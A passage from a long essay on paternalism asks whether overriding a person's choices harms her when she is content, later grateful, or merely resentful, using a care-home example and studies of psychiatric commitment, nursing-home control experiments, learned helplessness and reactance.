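| Yes | Yes | The son moves his mother by force. She cries every night, stops walking, and after four months can no longer climb stairs. |
| Yes | No | He hides her car keys on an icy evening, so she misses choir practice. She is furious, gets the keys back in the morning and sings the following week. |
| No | Yes | Staff at the home wash her, dress her and cook for her. She enjoys the attention, and within a year she can do none of these things herself. |
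| No | No | He moves her eye test to an earlier date without asking. She had nothing else on that day and doesn't mind. |

The woman who enjoys having the staff dress her is the easiest to overlook. She doesn't complain, the staff see a cheerful resident, and her son finds his Sunday visits much pleasanter than before. Only someone who remembers what she could do a year ago would notice anything had gone wrong.

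### Hurt and harm

In his work on the criminal law, Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in, such as her health, savings, friends or home. He contrasted harm with hurt, a feeling such as pain, fright or humiliation. Most hurts pass and leave a person's interests as they were, but one that is bad enough or lasts long enough can stop her getting on with her life. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his definition of legal paternalism, which lists psychological harm alongside physical and economic harm. So if the woman's anger turns into a depression that keeps her in bed for a year, her distress has led to damage.

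A person can also be harmed without feeling hurt. A thief who empties a woman's savings account harms her even if she dies without finding out.

Paternalists can do hidden harm of this kind. Suppose an old friend writes to the woman suggesting that they share a ground-floor flat. Her son thinks the plan is foolish and throws the letter away. She moves to the home, likes it well enough, and never learns about the offer. On Feinberg's account, her son has harmed her if she had a stake in living with her friend. Her ignorance makes no difference, because an interest in friendship is met only by actually having the friend.

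Many philosophers hold that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. On this account, the son harmed his mother if she would have had a better life in the flat, even if she is better off in the home than she was last winter. If the friend would have moved out after a fortnight and left her to pay the rent, the son did not harm her, although he had no way of knowing that.

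The comparison gives odd results when somebody else was ready to do the same thing. Suppose the social worker had also seen the letter and would have thrown it away if the son hadn't. The woman would then have missed the flat anyway, so on the simplest comparative account her son did not harm her. The social worker, who did nothing, did not harm her either. Yet the woman lost the flat because of what her son did.

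Non-comparative accounts avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury or disability, is enough to harm her. Someone who breaks the woman's hip harms her even if she was about to fall and break it anyway. The letter is harder to count as a case of harm on this kind of account, because the woman is warm, healthy and content. She is not obviously in a bad state, and her son seems only to have kept a benefit from her. Shiffrin's non-comparative account, from 1999, is broader. She connects harm with a gap between a person's will and her life or circumstances. Whether the son has harmed his mother then depends on whether her life can be at odds with her will when she doesn't know what she was offered.

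Shiffrin illustrates her account with a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but can't get their permission. He drops cubes of gold from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The cube is worth five million dollars, and the injured man agrees that he is better off on the whole. Shiffrin thinks he has still been harmed, though on a simple comparative account he has suffered no harm overall. She also thinks he has a serious complaint, because nobody may injure people to give them benefits they haven't asked for. A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of a burning car is in a different position, because she is preventing something worse. A son who moves his mother because she is likely to break her hip can compare himself to the rescuer, although his mother, unlike the man in the car, is awake and has said no. If he moves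 her because the food and company are better, he is more like the rich man, since he is imposing a benefit she hasn't asked for.

The comparative account is useful for measuring damage because it specifies what to look for. In *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014) define harm from a psychological treatment as a sustained deterioration that the treatment directly causes. They require it to be sustained because some temporary discomfort is often a necessary part of psychological change. They also distinguish the harm that patients perceive from the harm that objective measures show.

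A review by Duggan and colleagues began with a British trial of education and problem-solving sessions for adults with personality disorder. In 2012 the committee monitoring the trial's data noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people receiving the sessions than among the others. The trial's steering committee stopped recruitment because it could not rule out that the sessions were responsible. A participant could hardly have detected this from her own case, because people with the disorder also harm themselves without treatment. Duggan and colleagues then examined 82 publicly funded British trials. None of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report, and readers cannot tell from those reports whether none occurred or the researchers failed to record them.

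Hedonism blurs the distinction between distress and damage, because it counts distress as a loss of welfare in itself, but counts losing a friendship or a skill only for its effect on a person's feelings. A hedonist can still recognise some hidden losses. If the woman would have enjoyed the flat more than she enjoys the home, the son has deprived her of that extra pleasure, whether or not she knows it. But if lunch at the home is exactly as pleasant as lunch with her old friend would have been, a hedonist has to say that she has lost nothing. He can also say that being unable to dress herself does her no harm as long as the staff come promptly, though he has a practical reason to worry, since the home may one day be short of staff and she may have to lie in bed until noon.

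### Wronged without being upset or worse off

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves before you return. You never find out, so you are not upset, and you have lost nothing. Most people think he has wronged you anyway, because you have the right to decide who sleeps in your bed.

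People who mean well can do the same sort of thing. Suppose the social worker reads the woman's diary to find out whether she is depressed, finds nothing alarming, puts it back and tells nobody. The woman is no worse off and has no feelings about it. If she found out, she would still have good reason to object to the reading itself, rather than to any effect it had. Sabina's secret payment of Ernest's debts is similar, except that it leaves him richer.

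It is clearer to say that the social worker wronged the woman without damaging her than to count every wrong as a harm, because we could then no longer use the word "harm" to distinguish losing her health, friends or savings from being wronged in other ways. The social worker did set back her interest in privacy, and this could count as harm on Feinberg's account, which does not limit interests to health and money. Feinberg accepted that some wrongs leave a person better off, such as a broken promise that happens to suit the person it was made to, but he thought that few wrongs set back no interest at all. If we keep wrongs and harms separate, a helper who points out that the woman came to no harm has not answered her complaint.

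### Betting on a later thank-you

Parents who send a child to bed expect him to see the point of it one day. In a passage that Eric Chwang quotes, Dworkin calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of its wisdom. Dworkin thought it relies on what the child will come to welcome rather than what he welcomes now.

In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter turned this idea into a general theory. She held that only the person's actual consent can justify a paternalistic act, but that the consent can come afterwards. The person may give it explicitly, or may simply be disposed to give it if asked or told something she did not know. If the woman would now say "yes, you were right", that can be enough, even if nobody has asked her. It is not enough that any sensible person would agree, so the son can't justify his act by imagining what a more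 reasonable mother would say.

In Carter's theory, whether an act is justified depends on something that has not happened yet. If two sons move their mothers on identical evidence and with equal care, but only one mother later consents, only one son was justified. Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* rejects this result for people whose decisions are seriously impaired. If the man on Mill's bridge condemns the bystander for pulling him back, the bystander was still justified, provided he did not know at the time that the man would object. But the bystander may not pull him back again. Chwang, who defends subsequent consent, accepts that Carter's own version had faults and that her critics emphasized them.

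In psychiatry, the idea became an argument for compulsory treatment. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you" theory of commitment. A patient may refuse hospital because her illness prevents her from seeing that she needs it. Once treatment has worked, she will see it and may be grateful that the doctors ignored her refusal. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued more cautiously that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that doctors were right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". On his view, a grateful patient may still have a complaint about being forced.

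### What patients say afterwards

Researchers can test one prediction of Stone's theory by asking patients the same questions twice. For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed about 60 per cent of them again roughly a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need hospitalization, 33 (52 per cent) now said that they had needed it. Of 198 who had said that they did need it, only 9 (5 per cent) now said that they had not.

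Many of those 64 patients had entered hospital voluntarily, so the result supports Stone less than it seems to. Stone's argument depends most on the gratitude of patients who were committed or felt coerced, and they were the least likely to change their minds. Among the patients who had denied needing hospital and whom doctors had committed, 61 per cent still denied it at the second interview. Of the 45 who had denied needing hospital and felt coerced, 20 (44 per cent) later said they had needed it, compared with 13 of the 18 (72 per cent) who had denied it and did not feel coerced.

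The patients who changed their minds did not seem thankful either. On average, patients reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, and they felt no better about how others had treated them. Gardner and colleagues compare this with ordeals that many people have suffered because someone was unjust or insensitive. A person may believe that such an ordeal made her stronger without being grateful to whoever put her through it.

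A more recent study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, found a similar gap. By the time of discharge, two thirds of involuntary patients at two South African hospitals recognised that they had needed to be there, but only just over a third said they were pleased about it. Because the patients answered as they were leaving the hospital, some may have given more favourable answers out of politeness.

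The largest body of evidence comes from a European project on coercion in psychiatry. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (2010), recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven countries. They asked whether the patients now thought their admission was right or wrong, on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted any answer above 5 as approval. After one month 55 per cent approved, rising to 63 per cent after three months, when 24 per cent answered 10 and 13 per cent answered 0.

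Approval at three months also ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across countries, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and circumstances did not explain the variation. Priebe and colleagues noticed that patients tended to be more positive where the law protected them better, but they call this kind of interpretation speculative. Only about half of the eligible patients took part, and people who are angry with a hospital may be less willing to talk to researchers there.

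In a linked study at 20 other English hospitals, 45 per cent of patients approved of their admission after one month and 50 per cent after three. After a year, only 40 per cent of the 396 patients whom the English researchers could still interview thought their admission had been justified. Many people had dropped out by then, so these percentages do not describe the same group throughout, but they do not support the idea that gratitude simply grows with time. They also raise a problem for Carter, because it is not clear which answer counts as a patient's consent if she approves at three months and disapproves at twelve.

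Treatment on the ward also affected people's answers. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016), from the same European project, found that 57.7 per cent of patients who had been medicated by force approved of their admission after three months, against 64.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for diagnosis and how ill patients had been at the start.

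Some patients who disapprove object more to the method than to the aim. In interviews by Katsakou and her colleagues, patients who thought their admission was wrong said that less coercive help could have dealt with their problems, and they saw what had happened as a permanent threat to their independence. Ambivalent patients believed that they had needed treatment urgently and that hospital had prevented something worse, but they thought that help at home or a shorter voluntary stay might have worked as well. Asking only whether the admission was right would not capture this ambivalence.

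### Approval that the intervention produces

Suppose a doctor at the care home gives the woman a drug that makes her agree with whatever she hears, and she then thanks her son for moving her. Her thanks wouldn't be evidence that he was right, because the drug would have made her thank him even if he had been wrong. Carter's theory must therefore exclude approval that the intervention itself created. Otherwise, a paternalist could justify any intervention by making the person approve of it.

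Hospitals can influence a patient's opinion without any such drug. Patients depend on the staff, may want to go home soon, and hear from everyone around them how ill they were. A patient quoted in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* said that forced admission "had to happen", and added: "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The patient may well have been right about the admission, but part of the approval came from other people. Gardner and colleagues tried to reduce this influence by interviewing people after discharge and introducing the interviewer as a researcher rather than a member of staff. They also checked whether patients had just become more positive about everything, which seemed unlikely because their views of the coercion hadn't improved. But some patients may have had mixed feelings from the start and only admitted it when nobody was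 pressuring them.

Some approval that treatment has caused should still count, though. If a woman refuses food because she believes her neighbours have poisoned it, treatment aims to help her judge this better, and her judgement should then change. The weight of her approval depends on whether treatment has restored her ability to judge or has only changed her conclusion. A London study, *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009), supports the more hopeful interpretation. Most patients who regained the ability to make decisions about treatment later approved of what the doctors had decided for them, even if it went against their wishes at the time. Patients who did not regain it were less likely to approve.

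One weakness of this evidence is that doctors may take agreement with them as a sign of recovery. In the South African study, patients with better insight into their illness were more often pleased with their admission. But the insight scale also measured whether patients recognised that they had needed hospital, so a patient who thought her admission was a mistake would score lower partly for that reason. A fairer test would measure whether she can understand and weigh the facts, whatever she concludes from them.

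Interventions can also produce disapproval. Gardner and colleagues suggest that some patients may have turned against hospitalization because relatives or staff put needless pressure on them. In that case, a patient's lasting anger is good evidence of how people treated her, but weaker evidence of whether she needed to be in hospital.

Approval can also change slowly, without anyone trying to change it. Philosophers say that a person has adapted preferences when she has come to want less because less is available. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained about their health far less often than widowers did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. If welfare means getting what one wants or being content, such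 people seem to be doing well because they have given up hoping for more.

After a year in the home, the woman may stop asking to go back to her house. Her son will think she has discovered that she likes it there, but he sold the house in the spring, and she may simply have stopped wanting what she can't have. If he had kept the house and asked her again, a choice to stay would have been much better evidence that she liked the home. Adapting may end her distress, but neither that nor a free choice to stay would restore any strength or skill she had lost since the move.

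Paternalists can use the idea of adapted preferences to dismiss anyone's contentment with a life that looks bad from outside. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's contentment this way. Many of them know something about their lives that other people can only guess at, as Mr R. would after two years of paralysis. The paternalists' argument would also discredit the woman's first refusal, because fifty years in one house had shaped her wish to stay there, just as a year in the home shaped her wish to stay in the home. If circumstances discredit a preference merely by shaping it, she has never had one that anybody needs to respect. It is more reasonable to ask whether she would still hold the preference after learning how she came by it and being offered a real alternative.

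Patients' later gratitude may deserve more weight for some conditions than for others. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a 2026 review, describes many young patients who were later grateful for compulsory treatment, especially those who had good relationships with their carers and clinicians. It states that later gratitude does not usually justify paternalism in medicine, but reports an argument that anorexia is sometimes an exception. The argument is plausible when the alternative is death, because a patient who dies cannot reconsider. But reports of gratitude leave out patients who died despite treatment, and researchers may find it harder to reach those who now avoid doctors.

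### How well distress predicts damage

Researchers usually measure patients' experience of coercion with a short questionnaire about how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had over their admission. A patient can calmly report that she had no choice, so this is not quite a measure of distress. Patients' answers also match their legal status only loosely. *Exploring Patients' Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* cites a 2012 review in which about a quarter of legally detained patients did not feel coerced, while about a quarter of voluntary patients did.

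In the European project, involuntary patients who felt coerced recovered about as well as those who did not, which suggests that feeling coerced is not a good guide to damage. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) compared the two groups on a symptom scale from 24 to 168, on which higher scores are worse. Over three months, the average score fell from 54.0 to 38.0 among those who felt coerced and from 48.7 to 36.7 among those who did not. After Kallert and colleagues adjusted for the difference at the start and for other factors, the groups differed by less than half a point, which chance could easily explain. Only 225 patients did not feel coerced, but the study was still large enough to make a big effect on symptoms unlikely.

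But symptoms are only one outcome, and three months is a short time. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* reports on 825 American patients after discharge. Those who had felt more coerced were neither more nor less likely to take their medication and attend appointments.

The evidence on suicide attempts is more worrying. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Jordan and McNiel, which used data on 905 American psychiatric inpatients followed for a year after discharge. About two thirds had felt coerced into hospital, and 19 per cent of the whole group attempted suicide during the year. After adjustment for known risk factors, the odds of an attempt were 29 per cent higher among patients who had felt coerced, with a plausible range of 8 to 54 per cent. That is roughly 20 attempts for every hundred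 patients who felt coerced, compared with 16 for every hundred who did not.

This difference would matter a great deal if coercion caused it, but an observational study can't establish that. Relatives and doctors may have put more pressure on patients who were already in more danger, in ways the adjustment did not capture. The admission itself may also have done damage. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that involuntary hospitalisation raised deaths from suicide and overdose in cases where doctors might have disagreed about what to do. In either case, feeling coerced is a poor guide to which patients are at risk, since about four in five of those who felt coerced made no attempt and many who did not feel coerced made one.

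Patients' early opinion of their treatment may be more informative than how coerced they felt. In the English research, each extra point of first-week satisfaction on a ten-point scale went with about a 7 per cent lower rate of compulsory readmission within a year. Felt coercion was no longer a useful predictor once the researchers accounted for other factors. Dissatisfied patients might have noticed that the treatment was wrong for them, or their dissatisfaction might have led them to avoid help until the next crisis.

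Distress can also have lasting effects of its own. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* compared 53 voluntary patients who had previously experienced coercion with 87 who had not. Those with a history of coercion were less satisfied with some aspects of their present stay and felt more coerced, even after accounting for their state of health. If fear of another forced admission keeps someone away from doctors, her distress has led to damage because she has lost an option.

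In the European project, the measures that patients resented were not always the ones linked to worse results. McLaughlin and colleagues found that forced medication was associated with disapproval three months later, but it did not predict a longer stay once they allowed for how ill patients were. Seclusion, which means locking a patient in a room alone, was associated with about 25 extra days in hospital even after adjustment. It had no clear link with disapproval, though few patients experienced it. A hospital that relied on complaints to decide which practice to examine might look only at forced medication.

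Patients who have had more coercion sometimes improve more. In *Predicting coercion during the course of psychiatric hospitalizations*, a 2023 study, patients whom staff had secluded, restrained or forcibly medicated gained 21.1 points on a scale of general functioning, while the others gained 14.3. Someone can therefore go through an experience she hates and leave in a better state than she arrived, though the figures don't show that coercion helped, because the coerced patients started at a lower level and were still at a lower level when they left.

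It is harder to tell how often people are damaged by an intervention they are content with, because most of these studies rely on patients to report that something went wrong. Researchers can only find such damage by measuring how people fare and comparing them with similar people who did not get the help. Boys and parents in the Cambridge-Somerville programme, an American counselling trial, expressed appreciation for the help, but Duggan and colleagues recount that a follow-up thirty years later linked it to worse lives.

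## Does losing control over one's life do harm in itself?

Suppose the son finds his mother a warm home with good food, where the staff decide sensibly when she gets up, what she eats and who sits next to her. If people decline simply because others make their decisions, she will still come to some harm, and her son will miss it if he asks only whether each decision was a good one. Psychologists have looked for this harm since the 1970s, starting in nursing homes, where residents had few decisions left to make.

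### The houseplant experiment

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that many residents of institutions were frail partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment", and that giving some decisions back might reverse part of the decline. They picked two floors of a Connecticut nursing home with similar residents and randomly decided which floor got which treatment. On the fourth floor, the administrator told the 47 residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their own furniture, choose a plant to look after and pick which night to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator told 44 residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. These residents also got plants, which the nurses watered.

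Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more than those on the second in alertness, activity and general well-being. Not everyone took part in every measure, and the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, records happiness ratings for only 45 residents. On average, these ratings rose by 0.34 points on the fourth floor and fell by 0.15 on the second.

The follow-up made the experiment famous. In *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged* (1977), Rodin and Langer reported that after 18 months 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 per cent). They gave the difference a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result is from the one expected if the treatment had no effect, and chance alone produces a score that large about once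 in 600 tries.

The z-score was wrong. In a correction the next year, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, Rodin and Langer changed it to 1.73 and asked for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 12 tries. Few people noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in the trade publication McKnight's. Stuart McKelvie, a psychology professor who regularly taught the experiments, reread both papers in 2014 and told a mailing list that he saw no serious errors. In *Psych science*, another member, Tollefsrud (2014), posted a link to the correction. Popular versions are even less accurate. Neill (2010), in *Feel in control of your life?*, repeats the two percentages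 from a book, shortens the 18 months to six, and tells readers that they will live longer if they feel in control.

Coyne thinks that any effect on deaths was probably spurious, and Hall concludes that there was none. The figures don't support Hall's conclusion either. A rough 95 per cent range for the effect runs from 32 fewer deaths per hundred residents to 2 more, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit or with none. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 91 residents as separate cases when only the two floors were randomly assigned. A bout of flu or one very good nurse could have affected everybody on a floor. Hall also suggests that residents on higher floors might be fitter, though Langer and Rodin had tried to rule this out when they picked the floors.

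Even if the effect was real, the experiment didn't test the loss of control that matters in the woman's case, because nobody on the second floor lost any control they had had the week before. Rodin and Langer noted that about 25 per cent of the home's residents had died in the 18 months before the experiment, which is closer to the second floor's rate than to the fourth's. So the experiment, taken at face value, suggests that some extra responsibility helped people who had very little. The extra responsibility also came with a rousing talk and something to do each morning, and getting up to water a plant may itself have helped.

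### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz ran an even smaller but better controlled experiment in the same year. In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), he divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups for about two months, and the fourth had no visits. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and those in the third got unannounced visits. Schulz matched the visits so that these three groups got about the same amount of company.

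In Schulz's study of care home residents, those who chose when visitors came ended up healthier, more active and in better spirits than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who were only told the times did just as well. If there was really no difference between these two groups, the benefit came from being able to look forward to the visits, which a care home could provide without letting residents choose the times. With ten people in a group, though, Schulz could easily have missed a moderate difference between choosing the time and knowing it.

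The students stopped visiting when the study ended. In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed up with the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years later. The two groups that had benefited from controlling or predicting the visits had declined steeply in health and zest for life, while the other two groups had changed little. Missing the students can't be the whole explanation, because the residents with surprise visits had lost their students too. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the residents had attributed their improvement to the visits, which ended, whereas Langer and Rodin's administrator had encouraged residents to see themselves as capable, which they could keep doing after the researchers left.

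This is the closest these experiments come to testing the loss of control, and it suggests that giving someone control for a while and then withdrawing it may be worse than never giving it. But the evidence comes from two groups of ten, and some of these people had died or become ill by the last follow-up. Those who had only known the timetable also declined, not just those who had set it.

### Larger studies and looser ones

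Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with enough people to settle the question. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem* used much the same two messages as Langer and Rodin, with 14 residents in each group. The residents who heard the message about responsibility reported having more control, but a study of 28 people is too small to show much about health or anything about survival. More than thirty years after Langer and Rodin's experiment, Andresen and Puggaard could find no studies of whether a programme built around residents' own wishes for their days made them feel more autonomous (*Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, 2008). They planned one with 55 people in nine homes.

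Some researchers have studied whole institutions instead. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* argues that people often blame old age for dependency that nursing homes have produced. It also describes a reorganisation that made life there more homelike and resident-directed, after which adverse health events fell. The managers changed the building and the routines at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the residents' choices.

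Large surveys, by contrast, have many participants but are not experiments. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that the more in control of their lives people felt, the lower their risk of death, even after adjusting for age and other factors. It also found that when people's sense of control changed, their risk of death changed with it, and it describes this as a causal association. That claim is too strong, because someone whose heart is failing can do less each month and will truthfully report less control, so the illness could explain both the lost control and the death.

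Residents care about control over ordinary things. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of earlier research, mentions food, sleep, clothes, visitors, money and how to decorate a room, and reports that older people said autonomy was good for their well-being. Their testimony is good evidence that they value making these decisions, but weaker evidence that losing that control makes anyone ill.

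### What people will pay to decide

People usually want control because they expect to choose better for themselves than others would. To test whether they also want it for its own sake, an experimenter has to hold the expected result constant, and two groups of economists found ways to do this.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Because people may bet on themselves simply by overrating their chance of winning, the economists separately asked participants how likely they thought they and their partners were to get the answer right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. On average, they gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings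 from the bets to keep control of the result.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), one participant, the principal, could run a project herself or hand it to another, the agent, whose interests might differ from hers. Whoever ran the project also chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely.

1. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.
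2. Each option amounts to a lottery, with a known chance of one payment and a known chance of another.
3. Later, the economists showed her the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each.
4. If she cared only about the payments, the two sums should be equal. If she set a higher price on the lottery that came from handing over, she had been turning down a better gamble in order to stay in charge.

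Most principals had done that. On average, they valued the lottery they got by handing over control about 17 per cent more than the one they got by keeping it. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the chances in both lotteries were fixed and the principals could see them.

These experiments show that many people want to decide even when deciding gets them nothing else. On a desire theory of welfare, losing a decision they wanted to make leaves them worse off in that respect. On a hedonist theory, it harms them only if they feel worse, which neither experiment was designed to measure. The premium of 8 to 17 per cent is also modest. It comes from small bets in a laboratory, and a woman deciding where to spend the rest of her life might give up far more to keep control, but the figures don't support the idea that people put control above everything else.

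### Helplessness

The best-known explanation of how losing control could cause damage comes from experiments on dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped dogs into harnesses and gave them electric shocks. One group of eight could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group of eight received shocks of the same length but could not end them. A day later, they put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks jumped, but six of the eight that had no control failed to escape most of the shocks. Since both groups had received the same shocks in the harness, the difference had to come from control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

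In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. Drawing on brain research, they argued that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged distress. The other dogs had learned that they had control, and this protected them from becoming passive the next time. On this account, the woman needs regular experience of making decisions that work, and a comfortable home that never provides it could leave her less able to cope when something goes wrong.

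Experimenters have used loud noise to produce milder versions of this helplessness in people. In *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness*, people exposed to noise that they could neither control nor predict performed worse on a later task than people who had heard no noise. People who could control the noise, or could only predict it, did not perform worse, although lack of control mattered more than lack of warning. Schulz's residents showed much the same pattern. Perlmuter and Monty reviewed experiments in which even an illusion of control improved performance. If an illusion is enough, the staff could protect the woman from helplessness by asking which cardigan she wants and ignoring her wishes about everything else. She might do well under this arrangement, but she would still have a complaint about being managed.

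The dogs and the volunteers were suffering something unpleasant, such as electric shocks, so the experiments don't show that people become helpless when others make good decisions for them, such as choosing a lunch they enjoy. Helplessness is more plausible if the woman hates the home, asks repeatedly to leave, and finds that asking makes no difference.

### Reactance

People sometimes resist when others decide for them. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that someone who feels her freedom threatened becomes motivated to restore it, and called this reactance. The forbidden option becomes more attractive and the imposed one less so, whatever their merits. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues led students to expect that they could choose a record from a set they had rated, then told some of them that one of the records was no longer available. Those students tended to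 rate the unavailable record more highly than they had before.

Reactance can make a good decision turn out badly. If the son books an exercise class without asking, his mother may refuse to go to a class she would have joined on her own. She then loses strength because of how he arranged it, and he would have done better to leave the leaflet on the table. This harm depends on her being able to resist, which is much easier with a class than with a locked front door.

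Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tested that difference in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* by telling participants about a proposed lower speed limit. Those told that it would definitely take effect were more favourable to it than a comparison group, and those told that it might still fail were less favourable. So a son may meet the most resistance when he leaves the decision half open, and the least when he has already sold the house. Wortman and Brehm (1975) suggested that helplessness can also follow reactance, because people who expect to have control fight to keep it but give up when fighting repeatedly fails. An angry resident who becomes quiet may therefore have moved from reactance to helplessness.

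Reactance explains anger and refusal well, but most of the experiments measure opinions over minutes or hours, so they don't establish that being overridden does lasting damage. The psychiatric studies of perceived coercion found that patients who felt coerced recovered about as well as those who did not.

### Abilities that weaken

Mill's explanation in *On Liberty* is simpler. He wrote that the mental and moral powers, like the muscular ones, "are improved only by being used". Someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs no ability except imitation, so her judgement weakens, even if the plan is excellent and she is happy with it. Of the three mechanisms, this one best explains how good decisions can do harm, because it doesn't require the person to suffer or feel resentment.

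Avorn and Langer (1982) tested a related question with 72 residents in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*. One group practised a simple jigsaw puzzle over several sessions while staff helped with the pieces. A second group practised with only encouragement, and a third had no sessions. When everyone later did a puzzle alone, the encouraged residents had improved, while those who had received help did worse than before. However, the experiment lasted only weeks and measured one small skill. The helped residents might also have taken the help as a sign that the staff thought them incapable, and so lost confidence more than ability.

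Research on mental exercise, such as doing jigsaws, is only indirect evidence about judgement. Timothy Salthouse's *Mental Exercise and Mental Aging* (2006) reviewed the evidence for the "use it or lose it" view and found little sign that mentally active people decline more slowly as they age. They often score higher on mental tests, but they tended to score higher to begin with. Practice does improve the skill practised, so a woman who stops paying her own bills will probably get slower at it. Mill's larger claim, that people who stop making choices become worse at choosing in general, still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. It is most convincing for skills that need regular repetition and are hard to relearn at eighty, such as cooking a meal or finding the way to the shops.

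### People who would rather not decide

Many sick people want to hand their decisions to others. If not deciding were harmful in itself, doing so should leave them worse off. Degner and Sloan (1992), in *Decision Making During Serious Illness*, asked 436 newly diagnosed cancer patients who should choose their treatment, and 59 per cent wanted the doctor to. Among 482 members of the public, 64 per cent thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. Healthy people seem to be poor judges of how much control they will want when they are ill. A son who has never been seriously ill could likewise overestimate how much control his sick mother wants, and insist that she decide everything.

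Many people want someone else to decide but still want to be asked. Levinson, Kao and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,765 American adults for *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*. They found that 52 per cent preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, but 96 per cent wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. A patient who says "you decide, doctor" has delegated the decision, whereas the woman whose son signs the papers without telling her has not. People's willingness to delegate is therefore strong evidence against the idea that everyone needs to make their own decisions, but much weaker evidence that taking decisions away from people who want to keep them does no harm.

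Making a decision can hurt the person who makes it. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. Parents had usually made the decision in the United States, while doctors had usually made it in France. The American parents expressed more guilt and more torment about what might have been. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which participants imagined being in the parents' position. Those who had to choose felt worse than those for whom a doctor made the same choice, but they were still reluctant to give up the choice. This makes it hard to treat the economists' control premium as a measure of benefit, because people may pay to keep a decision that will make them miserable.

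Who makes the decision also matters, in ways that differ between families. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose their own puzzle, some did one that the experimenter, a stranger, had picked, and some did one they believed their mother had picked. The white American children worked hardest and solved most when they had chosen for themselves. Children from Japanese and Chinese families did best when they thought their mother had chosen.

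## Why can an agent who knows more still choose worse?

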